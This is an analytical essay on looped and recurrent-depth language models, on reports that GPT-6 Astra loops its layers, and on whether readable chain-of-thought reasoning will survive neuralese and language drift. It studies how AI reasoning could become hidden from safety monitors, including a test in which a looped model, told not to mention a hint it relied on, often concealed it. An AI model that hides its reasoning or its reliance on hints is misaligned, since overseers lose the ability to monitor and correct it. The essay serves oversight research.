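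Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, reached a different conclusion by following single puzzles. The error falls smoothly from round to round when averaged over many Sudokus, but on one hard Sudoku it usually drops quickly to a moderate level, stays there for many rounds, and then either vanishes almost at once or never does. In the failed cases, the hidden state often settles on a wrong answer. Ren and Liu's explanation is that these answers break few rules and no small change can improve them.

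HRM also sometimes failed to solve a Sudoku with only one empty cell, and on very easy puzzles it kept a correct solution only about 75% of the time. This happened because it was trained only on extremely hard puzzles, which seldom required it to leave a nearly finished grid unchanged. Adding partly solved copies of the puzzles to the training data fixed this and raised the score on hard Sudokus from 55.0% to 59.9%. Ren and Liu then raised it to 96.9% by giving the model more guesses, using altered copies of each puzzle and differently trained versions of the network.

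Rodrigues and Kang's interventions show that HRM's hidden state holds a developing solution. Freezing the slow state near the start lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 points, but by the eighth round freezing it had little effect. Copying in the state from another puzzle shifted the output towards that puzzle's given numbers. On mazes, the fast state carried most of the unfinished route, and replacing it from the fourth round on made about half of the valid paths invalid.

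These findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Rodrigues and Kang averaged over many puzzles, and an average can improve steadily even if each puzzle is solved suddenly, at a different round. HRM appears to hold a complete draft, change it to reduce conflicts, and sometimes get stuck. Computer scientists call this local search, and it can solve hard puzzles. But it compares whole drafts, whereas AlphaZero works out where individual moves lead. Ge and Liao argue that the model is refining rather than guessing, but they rely on decoded drafts, as Wang and colleagues did.

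### Larger networks

TRM does not improve with size the way language models usually do. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the network to four layers and halved the updates to keep the computation similar, its Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. She suspects that a larger network memorises a thousand puzzles too easily, but has no theory to support this.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad scaled the version of TRM with attention from 7 million to 27 million parameters, and it fell to 0% on both Sudoku and mazes. With the same increase in size, their own variant, an Attractor Model, rose from 54.3% to 91.4% on Sudoku and from 46.7% to 93.1% on mazes. The collapse is therefore a weakness of TRM's training, not of repeated revision in general. However, their variant is worse than TRM at 7 million parameters. Nobody knows whether it would keep improving beyond 27 million, which is still tiny.

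In December 2025 these models were still well behind the strongest open competition entry, which scored 24.0% on ARC-AGI-2, about three times TRM's result on the public puzzles. ARC Prize nevertheless gave Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper first place in its paper awards.

### Looping to predict a world

Looped World Models (June 2026) applies repeated hidden computation to a different part of planning, predicting what an action will do. For each action, the model runs the same block of layers several times to refine its estimate of the environment's next state. That state is the starting point for the next action. In each loop, the model multiplies the old state by factors between 0 and 1 before adding new values, which helps keep the numbers from growing out of control.

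Lu and colleagues also let the model run through a whole sequence of actions before it describes the outcome. They argue that predicting every intermediate observation uses up capacity on details a planner may not need. They tested a version with about one billion parameters on ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory for school-level science experiments. After five actions, its description of the result matched the true one word for word in 68.4% of cases, compared with 47.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Its accuracy was about the same after one action as after five, so errors did not accumulate. On ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, Claude scored slightly higher, 53.0% to 51.6%.

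Lu and colleagues' model relies on language, because both environments are described in text and the scores compare strings of words. The tests measured prediction rather than planning, since the model didn't have to choose actions. Lu and colleagues compared it with commercial models but not with an unlooped model of the same size, and they leave a breakdown of the gains to later work. The loops may well help, but these results can't show how much.

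### Goals, knowledge and transfer

All the planners in this section have a goal fixed in advance. AlphaZero has to win, Dreamer has to collect reward, and HRM has to reproduce the one correct grid. HRM and TRM depend especially on a fixed goal, because their training compares every draft with the correct grid. A request to organise a conference has many acceptable answers, so there is no single correct one to compare drafts with. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that her model, TRM, can give only one answer to a question, and Ge and Liao leave open whether the approach extends to language, where no single state is the right one to settle on.

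These planners also learn only the task they are trained on. A network trained on Sudoku has not learned to solve mazes, and even the best design for one may fail at the other. The version of TRM without attention scored 87.4% on Sudoku and zero on mazes. DreamerV3 uses the same settings for every task but learns each one separately.

Wang and colleagues write that language is "a tool for human communication, not the substrate of thought itself". Their results with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) support this for puzzles but don't settle it for open-ended tasks. HRM neither reasons in language nor learns from it, and its narrowness could come from either lack.

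Testing models that learned from text but may not write before answering helps separate the effects of training on text from those of writing at run time. Ward and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 dozens of different tasks in ordinary English and had it answer immediately. It did well on school-leaving exams but badly on puzzles that require search, so it kept its broad knowledge and its ability to accept new goals but had trouble with search. This suggests that breadth comes mostly from the training data, while writing at run time mostly makes longer plans possible. Training on text may also pass on habits of reasoning.

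Language can also be used to tell a system what to do. TRM's identifier is an instruction too, but it works only for puzzles that the network has trained on, whereas a sentence can describe a task that nobody has set before. Example grids could also do this, if the result that Wang and colleagues report for larger datasets holds up. A planner therefore needs some flexible way to receive a goal, and language is the most general one available.

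The broad training data can include video as well as text. Lu and colleagues point to video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Genie, which learn from large collections of video how scenes change and can serve as simulators. A planner could learn a lot about the physical world this way, but video contains much less about budgets, contracts or why an earlier plan failed, which people mostly record in words.

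## Recurrent depth in a released frontier model: GPT-6 Astra

The looped models described so far are research systems with at most a few billion parameters. In September 2026 the technique apparently reached a leading commercial product, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That model was trained on text, receives its goals in text and writes out its reasoning.

### What OpenAI has said about the design

On 1 September the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth, meaning it runs some layers several times before producing each token. According to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026), the report added that OpenAI made limited use of the technique and that Astra's chain of thought should stay readable. Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the claim rests on one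 anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development".

Safety researchers reacted strongly because they rely on written reasoning to see what a model is doing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on social media within hours that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops. According to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, OpenAI referred Transformer back to this post when it asked for more, though Pachocki promised further details of the architecture later. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

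Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, notes that Pachocki's sentence would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. He still thinks it highly likely that Astra loops.

OpenAI has not published a loop count. It has not published GPT-4's number of layers either, so nobody outside the company can turn "a factor of two" into a figure. The blog Astral Codex Ten assumes 120 layers for GPT-4, which would cap Astra at 240 layers of processing. Several designs would reach that cap:

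| Layers that run once | Layers in the loop | Loops | Total processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 2 | 240 layers |
| 0 | 80 | 3 | 240 layers |
| 0 | 60 | 4 | 240 layers |
| 60 | 20 | 9 | 240 layers |

Outside estimates match the first three rows. Astral Codex Ten guesses two to four loops, and the online essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four. The essay assumes that the underlying network is somewhat shallower than GPT-4 but at least half as deep. Both guesses are reasonable if most of the network loops, but Kahn describes the loop as covering only a portion of it. If that portion is short enough, the same total depth would allow many more loops.

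OpenAI also hasn't described Astra's cache or said whether Pachocki's figure covers one token or a whole answer. If loops share a cache, hidden work can build up from token to token, and a figure for one token would understate it. There is some reason to expect separate caches. The developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice, found that sharing the cache between the two passes halved its size but made the model worse, so they released the version with separate caches.

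### The case that this is a small step

The main defence of Astra is that depth matters, but not how a developer achieves it. Astral Codex Ten argues that a network that loops to reach eight layers is no worse for oversight than an ordinary eight-layer network, since neither produces any text between layers. Developers have been adding layers for years, from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3, without anyone treating it as a threat to readable reasoning.

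The essay on Astra's architecture speculates that a looped network might, if anything, be slightly easier to understand than an ordinary one of equal depth, because it has fewer distinct weights and so can compute a narrower range of things.

The little direct evidence supports the defence. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, compared open looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth. They measured how well each model's written reasoning revealed what its answer depended on, and found no sign that the looped models were systematically worse. Because the models also differed in their training data, the comparison could have missed a modest effect of looping.

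Pachocki's range is also unremarkable by historical standards. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token, according to Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*. If active parameters grow with the square root of training computation, and training computation grows fivefold a year, then depth grows by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, a year. At that rate, depth would double over the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra.

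The savings from looping appear modest too. Raschka describes SMELT, a September 2026 study of mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. The researchers ran the middle half of the layers twice, then narrowed the hidden states to keep the total arithmetic about the same. They estimated that such a model needs 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. Schwethelm and colleagues had found a small loss from looping, so this result suggests that careful design can turn that loss into a small gain. Kahn cites studies showing savings of 50% to 90%, which are hard to reconcile with either result.

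Raschka concludes that The Information overestimated what looping contributes to Astra, and credits better training methods and data for most of the improvement.

### The case that it matters

Critics worry less about Astra's present depth than about how easily OpenAI could increase it. A developer who wants a deeper ordinary model has to train the extra layers throughout pretraining and cannot add more once training ends. A looped model can do most of its training with few loops and then run more, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. The essay's author replied to a reader that, if large loop counts prove practical, someone is much more likely to build a looped transformer with 10,000 serial operations between tokens than an ordinary one that deep.

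Greenblatt described the loop count as adjustable and said OpenAI may have set it low for now. He asked whether the company could already get better results by running Astra much deeper, and whether the new design makes depth the natural thing to scale in the next training run. According to Infobae, Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, warned that OpenAI could massively increase recurrence.

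Whether Astra can usefully run more loops depends on how OpenAI trained it. Increasing the number of loops worked for Huginn, which was trained with varying loop counts, but not for Ouro. If Astra was trained with a small fixed number of loops, adding more would probably harm its performance until OpenAI trained it further.

Large looped models have also tended to use fewer loops over time. In the essay's literature survey, which an AI model compiled, the count falls from an average of 32 in Huginn to two in Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026. In one set of small experiments, ordinary looped transformers began to degrade between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, while a stabilised version trained with up to twelve. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought little improvement and made training slower and less stable.

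These models are all much smaller than Astra, so the best loop count at its scale is unknown. But a developer has to split a fixed amount of computation between running more loops per token and generating more tokens, and at present using a few loops per token appears to work best.

A further objection is that even a doubling may be too much. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, proposed that a model relies mainly on text if no chain of more than 100,000 serial operations bypasses the text. By his count, one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations, so GPT-3 could have looped 250 times and still met this standard. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thinks such limits are far too loose. He called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound" and said experts in circuit complexity had told him that a limit on depth rules out little unless it is very low.

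Irving's point applies equally to ordinary frontier models, which are already that deep. It also concerns what networks could compute in principle, and trained models have done much less. GPT-5.4, for example, managed only seven steps on Xu and colleagues' maps without writing. The theoretical limit therefore offers little reassurance, and better training could raise the practical one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI stopped here, and called for an industry-wide technical standard. The Information reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique too, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*. flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old* recalls that a year earlier, researchers from all three companies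 had joined Korbak and colleagues in asking developers to document any decision to adopt such a design; one sentence about GPT-4 provides little of that documentation.

### Why Astra's written reasoning is less informative

OpenAI agrees in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, that Astra's written reasoning gives less insight into its behaviour than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the cause is disputed.

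Pachocki wrote in his reply that the trend had reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". He gave three in *An Alien Mind*, three days after the release. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Second, models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining has made models much more capable without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's study of no-CoT performance only partly supports the third reason, because it found that architecture matters as well as pretraining.

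The third reason is also hard to separate from looping. OpenAI measured pretraining by how well the model predicts text, and looped layers improve text prediction for a model of a given size. If Astra loops, some of the apparent improvement in pretraining may come from greater depth.

Redwood Research, which suspects that greater depth is part of the cause, points out that GPT-4 may be the wrong model to compare Astra with. Open models have barely deepened since 2023, and OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower. Astra could then be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors and still be within Pachocki's range. At the usual growth rate of 1.22 times a year, depth would take more than five years to triple.

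A rough calculation shows that depth could have had a large effect. The essay on Astra cites experiments with open models in which using about 1.3 times as many layers doubled the no-CoT time horizon. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about six, raising GPT-5.5's from 3 minutes to about 19. That is within the 15 to 40 minutes that researchers thought most likely for Astra, but the match could easily be a coincidence. The essay's author has little confidence in the 1.3 figure, repeated layers probably help less than new ones, and GPT-5.5's depth is unknown.

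Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled test by changing only the loop count. They gave Ouro questions along with the correct answer, presented as a user's guess, and another model judged whether Ouro's written reasoning acknowledged relying on the guess. When the prompt told Ouro not to mention the guess, going from four loops to eight lowered the smaller model's acknowledgement score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. Scores changed little on five of the eight tasks. More loops can make the same model's written reasoning less informative, at least on some tasks. But Ouro has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained with four loops, so the result is weak evidence about the size of any effect in Astra.

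Raschka's simpler explanation is that more capable models make fewer mistakes and so write less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and he doubts that anyone finds Sol much harder to interpret because it uses fewer tokens. Astra likewise needs fewer tokens than Sol to reach the same accuracy. Its shorter text could come from better pretraining, extra depth or both. OpenAI could test this by training similar models with and without the loop, but it has not published such a comparison.

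### What Astra still writes

Looping adds computation before each token but does not by itself suppress written reasoning. Astra still reasons in writing before it answers, and Raschka found that it does not consistently write less than Sol across its effort settings. When it had to answer immediately, it followed every chain of ten look-ups but solved fewer than a third of the sudokus. OpenAI thus appears to have moved some computation out of text to get more from a model of a given size, while leaving the harder reasoning, especially search, in words.

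That does not show that hard reasoning requires words. According to The Information, OpenAI limited the looping to keep the chain of thought readable, so Astra reasons in words partly because of company policy. Astral Codex Ten argues that looping until a problem is solved is also technically difficult, because models learn to reason at length partly from human writing and have no comparable record of looping to imitate. Huginn and the puzzle solvers learned to use their loops without such a record, but none of them learned to plan open-ended tasks that way.

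## Whether written deliberation is a passing phase

Astra still reasons in words, partly because OpenAI wants it to. Researchers disagree about whether later models will. Some expect a switch to neuralese, the informal name for reasoning done entirely in a model's internal vectors. Others expect written reasoning to last because it works better than the alternatives, or because developers will insist on it. It could also last in a form that people can't read.

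### The case for leaving text behind

The best-known argument is that a token carries little information. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group published in April 2025, assumes a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so each token carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, each about that size. Feeding the whole state back into the model could therefore pass on over 1,000 times as much information.

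Latent vectors can hold more than tokens, but models may not use the extra capacity. When a model reasons in text, only results that have to return from upper layers to lower ones must pass through a token. When Ouali and colleagues increased the number of vectors from 8 to 32, their model's accuracy on grade-school problems fell by almost half. *Latent-GRPO*, the latent method with the best results on hard mathematics, uses vectors that are roughly blends of words.

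A second argument is that passing a vector from each token to the next slows reinforcement learning less than it slows pretraining. In pretraining, an ordinary transformer processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, but a model that passes vectors has to process them in order. In reinforcement learning, the model already writes its text one token at a time. Reinforcement learning has also grown quickly. xAI's announcement of Grok 4 in 2025 suggested that training after pretraining took about as much computation as pretraining.

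Long deliberation is also expensive because developers pay for every token. *Reflections on Neuralese*, an early essay on Coconut, notes that continuous thoughts cut GPT-2's reasoning tokens to between a third and a tenth of the original number. Coconut trailed written steps by nearly nine points on GSM8K, so the essay's description of the performance as roughly equivalent is generous. Kahn adds a commercial motive, since rivals can train a smaller model on a leading model's written reasoning and would find hidden reasoning harder to copy.

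Astra may already show part of this shift. According to *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), it settles on a correct line of reasoning earlier than other models, works out elementary steps internally and writes only the crucial ones. The researchers studied reasoning that Astra wrote out for them, which could differ from its hidden chain of thought. On open models, where they could compare the two, both led to about the same accuracy.

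### The forecast for March 2027

In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain has thousands of AI researchers at work by March 2027. One of their breakthroughs is "neuralese recurrence and memory", which lets a model reason for longer without writing its thoughts down. The scenario compares older models to a person with short-term memory loss who has to put everything on paper. The new model also stores its long-term memories as vectors, which its copies can share. Models could therefore come to use neuralese for memory as well as for reasoning.

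The forecasters guessed that real companies had not yet done this because the gain was small compared with the loss of training efficiency. They expected a much better tradeoff by April 2027, because techniques would improve and a larger share of training would come after pretraining.

As of December 2026, that date is still a few months away. Looped layers have apparently reached a leading product half a year ahead of the scenario, but in a weaker form. Astra seems to feed its hidden state back only while it works on a single token. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* contrasts this with older recurrent networks, whose hidden state builds up over a whole text. By Fabien Roger's method of counting, 240 layers of processing per token would come to about 1,000 serial operations, far below his limit of 100,000 for models that rely mainly on text.

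No leading developer is known to have released a model that reasons in continuous thoughts, but researchers are still working on the idea. Redwood Research points to a 2026 design called the full-bandwidth transformer, which can carry unreadable state through its entire context. Such designs would be a much larger change than looping. If one forward pass has an opaque serial depth of 10,000, a thousand continuous thoughts in a row have a depth of 10 million, hundreds of times that of any open model with a written chain of thought.

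In February 2026, the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). At that pace, the 23 months from April 2025 to March 2027 would become about 35, which moves the predicted breakthrough to roughly March 2028. This adjustment is crude, because an architecture can arrive early even when benchmark scores lag.

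The best evidence against the forecast would be to find that developers spend most of their computation on reinforcement learning and still don't think vectors are worth using, because the training penalty would then no longer explain the delay.

### Reasoning that was latent all along

The position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) instead makes a claim about existing models. It compares three accounts of why extra computation helps a model. In the first, the reasoning happens in a path through hidden states, and the text is a partial report of it. In the second, the text itself is the reasoning. In the third, the medium hardly matters, and the model gains from additional serial computation of any kind.

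Wang favours hidden states as the default object of study. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's hidden states whether an answer is right before it appears in the text, and can then stop the model early with little loss. They have also improved reasoning by adjusting a few internal features, without asking for written steps. Extra computation alone doesn't explain why those particular features matter.

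Some of Wang's evidence has weakened. Wang cites Coconut as a working latent method that beats written reasoning on tasks with backtracking, but its advantage in GPT-2 came almost entirely from the staged training. Even if hidden states do most of the reasoning, a model may still need the text. Wang accepts that written steps can be essential when a task forces a model to break a problem down explicitly. Long serial problems, such as the rotation task of He and colleagues, are plausible examples.

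The paper says that experiments with equal computation would overturn its conclusion if they repeatedly showed that changing the written steps affects answers more than changing the hidden states does, or that extra computation alone produces the gains now credited to hidden states. Few studies have held computation equal, so the question is open.

### Why text has lasted so far

Written reasoning started with habits that models pick up from human text, and no comparable collection of vectors exists for them to learn from. A model that planned in vectors would have to discover its own methods and then translate its plans into emails, code or instructions that people can use.

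Parallel training is another advantage of text, and it probably explains why looping reached a commercial product before continuous thoughts did. An ordinary transformer can learn from a 1,000-token page in one pass. A model that loops twice takes as long as two passes, because each loop can still process all the positions together. A model that passes a vector from every token to the next needs up to 1,000 passes, one after another.

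Discrete steps are also useful outside the model. Programs can check them, and a compiler or search engine accepts only text. Pachocki says that mixing reasoning with messages makes the reasoning harder to monitor, but that mixing is also a reason for models to keep using words. Copies of one model could exchange vectors, as in the scenario, and some researchers have long speculated that this would be easier for groups of agents, but models from different companies don't share a vector format.

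Recent history fits this view. Redwood Research notes that developers have obtained more serial computation by letting models reason at greater length rather than by building much deeper models. Exceptions include Kimi K3, an open Chinese model whose recurrent components make it unusually deep for its number of layers.

Written reasoning would look much less necessary if a model that passed hidden states from token to token matched one that reasons in text on long, open-ended tasks, using the same total computation. The closest results so far are on competition mathematics, in models of about seven billion parameters.

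### What an extra loop has to save

With a fixed amount of compute, a model that loops more can write fewer tokens. Suppose a model with 100 layers solves a problem with 6,000 tokens of reasoning, and running one token through all the layers takes one unit of compute. The table shows how many tokens the model could write with the same 6,000 units if it looped.

| Design | Cost per token | Tokens for 6,000 units | Text it must save to break even |
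|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer runs once | 1 | 6,000 | none |
| Half the layers run twice | 1.5 | 4,000 | 33% |
| Every layer runs twice | 2 | 3,000 | 50% |
| Every layer runs four times | 4 | 1,500 | 75% |
| Four loops for one token in ten, one for the rest | 1.3 | about 4,600 | 23% |

Every row has the same total amount of serial work. Six thousand tokens at 100 layers each take 600,000 layers of processing, and so do 1,500 tokens at 400 layers each. Looping changes how often the model turns a result into a token. The model that writes more has 6,000 places to store results, which helps in a search that has to keep track of dead ends. The model that loops four times per token has only 1,500, but it can pass a much richer state from one loop to the next.

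The last row suggests why developers might want to use loops only for difficult tokens, as Ouro's exit gate allows. Shorter text also saves computation that the table doesn't include, because each new token has to attend to all the earlier ones.

The trade-off looks worse for an agent. If it reads 50,000 tokens of code before writing 6,000 tokens of reasoning, a second loop through every layer adds 50,000 units just for the reading. Even eliminating the written reasoning entirely wouldn't offset that, so the loop would be worthwhile only if it made the model better or allowed it to replace a larger network.

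There is little evidence on whether more loops make a model write less. Wang and colleagues found that the Ouro models wrote about as many tokens with eight loops as with four on most tasks. Eight loops took twice as much computation per token, though the models had been trained with only four. Raschka accepts that more loops may shorten a model's reasoning, but developers can get the same effect from a larger model.

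### Text that stops being ordinary language

Models could also keep reasoning in text while the language of that text changes. Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer, so the model can write its reasoning in any way that helps. *How AI is learning to think in secret* uses the name "Thinkish" for reasoning that still consists of word tokens but has drifted from ordinary English.

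In mild cases the result is jargon. Users of Anthropic's Claude models have built translators for phrases such as "owner-gated", meaning only owners may do something. In more serious cases it looks like nonsense. METR found internal reasoning made of broken phrases and stray quotation marks when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, October 2025) found illegible passages in the otherwise valid reasoning of frontier models. Removing them considerably harmed performance, according to *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026). The passages therefore seem useful to the model, but the deletion test can't show what they do. They might express intermediate results in a private code, or mainly provide extra positions to compute in, as filler does.

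Sullivan and Koller tried to explain when this drift happens. They define a model's language drift as

LD(π) = E_x [ D_KL( P(*z*, *y* | *x*) ‖ π(*z*, *y* | *x*) ) ],

where *x* is a question, *z* the reasoning, *y* the answer, P the distribution of what people would write and π that of the model. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and grows as the model gives less probability to things that people would write.

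They prove three theorems. The first is that training a model to imitate written solutions limits how far its reasoning can drift, because the solutions come from a fixed source. The second is that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers sets no such limit, because the reasoning can take any form that produces them. The third is that for any limit a developer sets on drift, some model beyond it earns a higher reward. From the third theorem they conclude that developers cannot keep frontier reasoning readable without hurting performance.

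That conclusion is too strong, because the definition counts correct answers as drift. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time, and a model writes the same reasoning as people but is right 99% of the time. Its drift is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01), or about 0.14. At 99.99% accuracy the drift is about 0.60, and it grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, even though the reasoning stays the same.

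Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model wrote ordinary wrong reasoning and then gave the right answer on tasks people usually fail, that would mean the words had changed meaning. But a model could also write, in clear English, correct reasoning that few people would have thought of, and the definition counts that as drift too.

Their experiments are more informative. They trained each of three small base models on GSM8K ten times, five with reinforcement learning and five on written solutions. They then cut each chain of thought off at ten different points and asked three other models, which had not seen the question, to guess the answer it would reach. The answer should be easier to guess if the other models can follow the reasoning.

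| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Readability compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma, 1 billion parameters | 3% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 61% | 79% | +0.02 |

The last column gives the area between the two readability curves, and a negative number means that reinforcement learning made the reasoning harder to follow. This happened with Llama and Gemma, which had to learn something new, but not with Qwen, which could mostly solve the problems already and gained largely by learning to stop after its answer. The gaps for Llama and Gemma remained when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy.

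This supports the idea that models drift when they learn new skills, but the contrast rests on a single model that didn't drift. The drifted text was also far less garbled than the nonsense in GPT-5's reasoning, and no experiment tested the claim that limiting drift lowers reward. DeepSeek's penalty for switching languages is some evidence for that claim, since it made R1-Zero's reasoning more readable but hurt the model's performance.

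Separately trained copies of Llama and of Gemma also had more trouble reading each other's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after imitation, so each copy's reasoning seems to have changed in a different way. This makes a general translator unlikely. *How AI is learning to think in secret* suggests that another instance of the same model might translate, which is still possible because the two would share the same weights.

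*The unintelligibility is ours* argues that incentives push the other way. It compares the drifted reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to notes typed in a private shorthand, and predicts that strange reasoning will become rarer as long as it is less efficient than English. Jose's deletion test did not compare the two. The odd passages helped more than leaving them out, but plain English might have helped just as much.

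Drift from ordinary language would look less likely if outside readers could follow models' reasoning as well as before while reinforcement learning kept growing. The record up to December 2026 is mixed. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that its models' reasoning was "generally interpretable" but warned that this might not last. In September, Pachocki gave three reasons why the company could rely on written reasoning less and less, and drift was not among them.

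Text that had drifted away from human language would still be a sequence of tokens that the model can store and read back. A system that planned this way would depend on writing but hardly on human language. *AI 2027* lists this kind of text as an alternative to neuralese, in the form of artificial languages that are more efficient than English and hard for people to interpret.

### Text kept on purpose

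Readable reasoning lets people see how a system reached a decision, so developers may decide to keep it even if it has drawbacks. In July 2025 Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, including Pachocki, argued for this. They warned that readable reasoning could disappear if developers use more reinforcement learning, reward the reasoning for looking good, or adopt architectures that reason in vectors.

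They asked developers to measure how informative their models' reasoning is, publish the results and take them into account when deciding what to train and release. If the measure fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. The paper gives the individual researchers' views and does not commit any company to these steps. The researchers also accepted that a developer might sometimes be right to make a model's reasoning slightly less readable for a large improvement in its behavior.

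Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, treated the principle as firmer than that. According to Kahn, after the first report about Astra's design and before Pachocki replied, Adler wrote that OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the AI industry.

Pachocki writes that OpenAI has tried not to supervise its models' reasoning, so that they have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. The company hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users mainly so that there would be no pressure to make it presentable.

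This rule protects the honesty of the text but not its readability. If nobody rewards or penalises the reasoning, as OpenAI chose, it can drift into shorthand. If a developer rewards readable text, as DeepSeek did with R1, the reasoning may become a polished account that reveals less about what the model is doing.

Companies' later statements show continued interest but no binding promise. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists norms around chain of thought among the highlights of its safety work. Shah and Farquhar think their team helped persuade the field not to dismiss such reasoning as unfaithful. Pachocki hopes to strengthen monitoring and combine it with tools that read a network's internal activity. Yet an OpenAI job advertisement, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, mentions "preparing for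 potential losses" of the ability to monitor chains of thought.

Outsiders are now asking for disclosures that would show a retreat from written reasoning. Redwood wants companies to report opaque serial depth. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) breaks monitoring into a sequence of five conditions, each with an indicator that a developer could report. When several indicators show a problem, the earliest one in the sequence marks where monitoring first failed.

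If a developer adopted much less readable reasoning because it performed better, that would be the clearest evidence against relying on developers to keep reasoning readable voluntarily. Astra is a weak test, because OpenAI may have given up little by limiting the model's loops. A strong test would need a model that reasons in vectors and clearly outperforms rivals that reason in text, and no company is known to have one.
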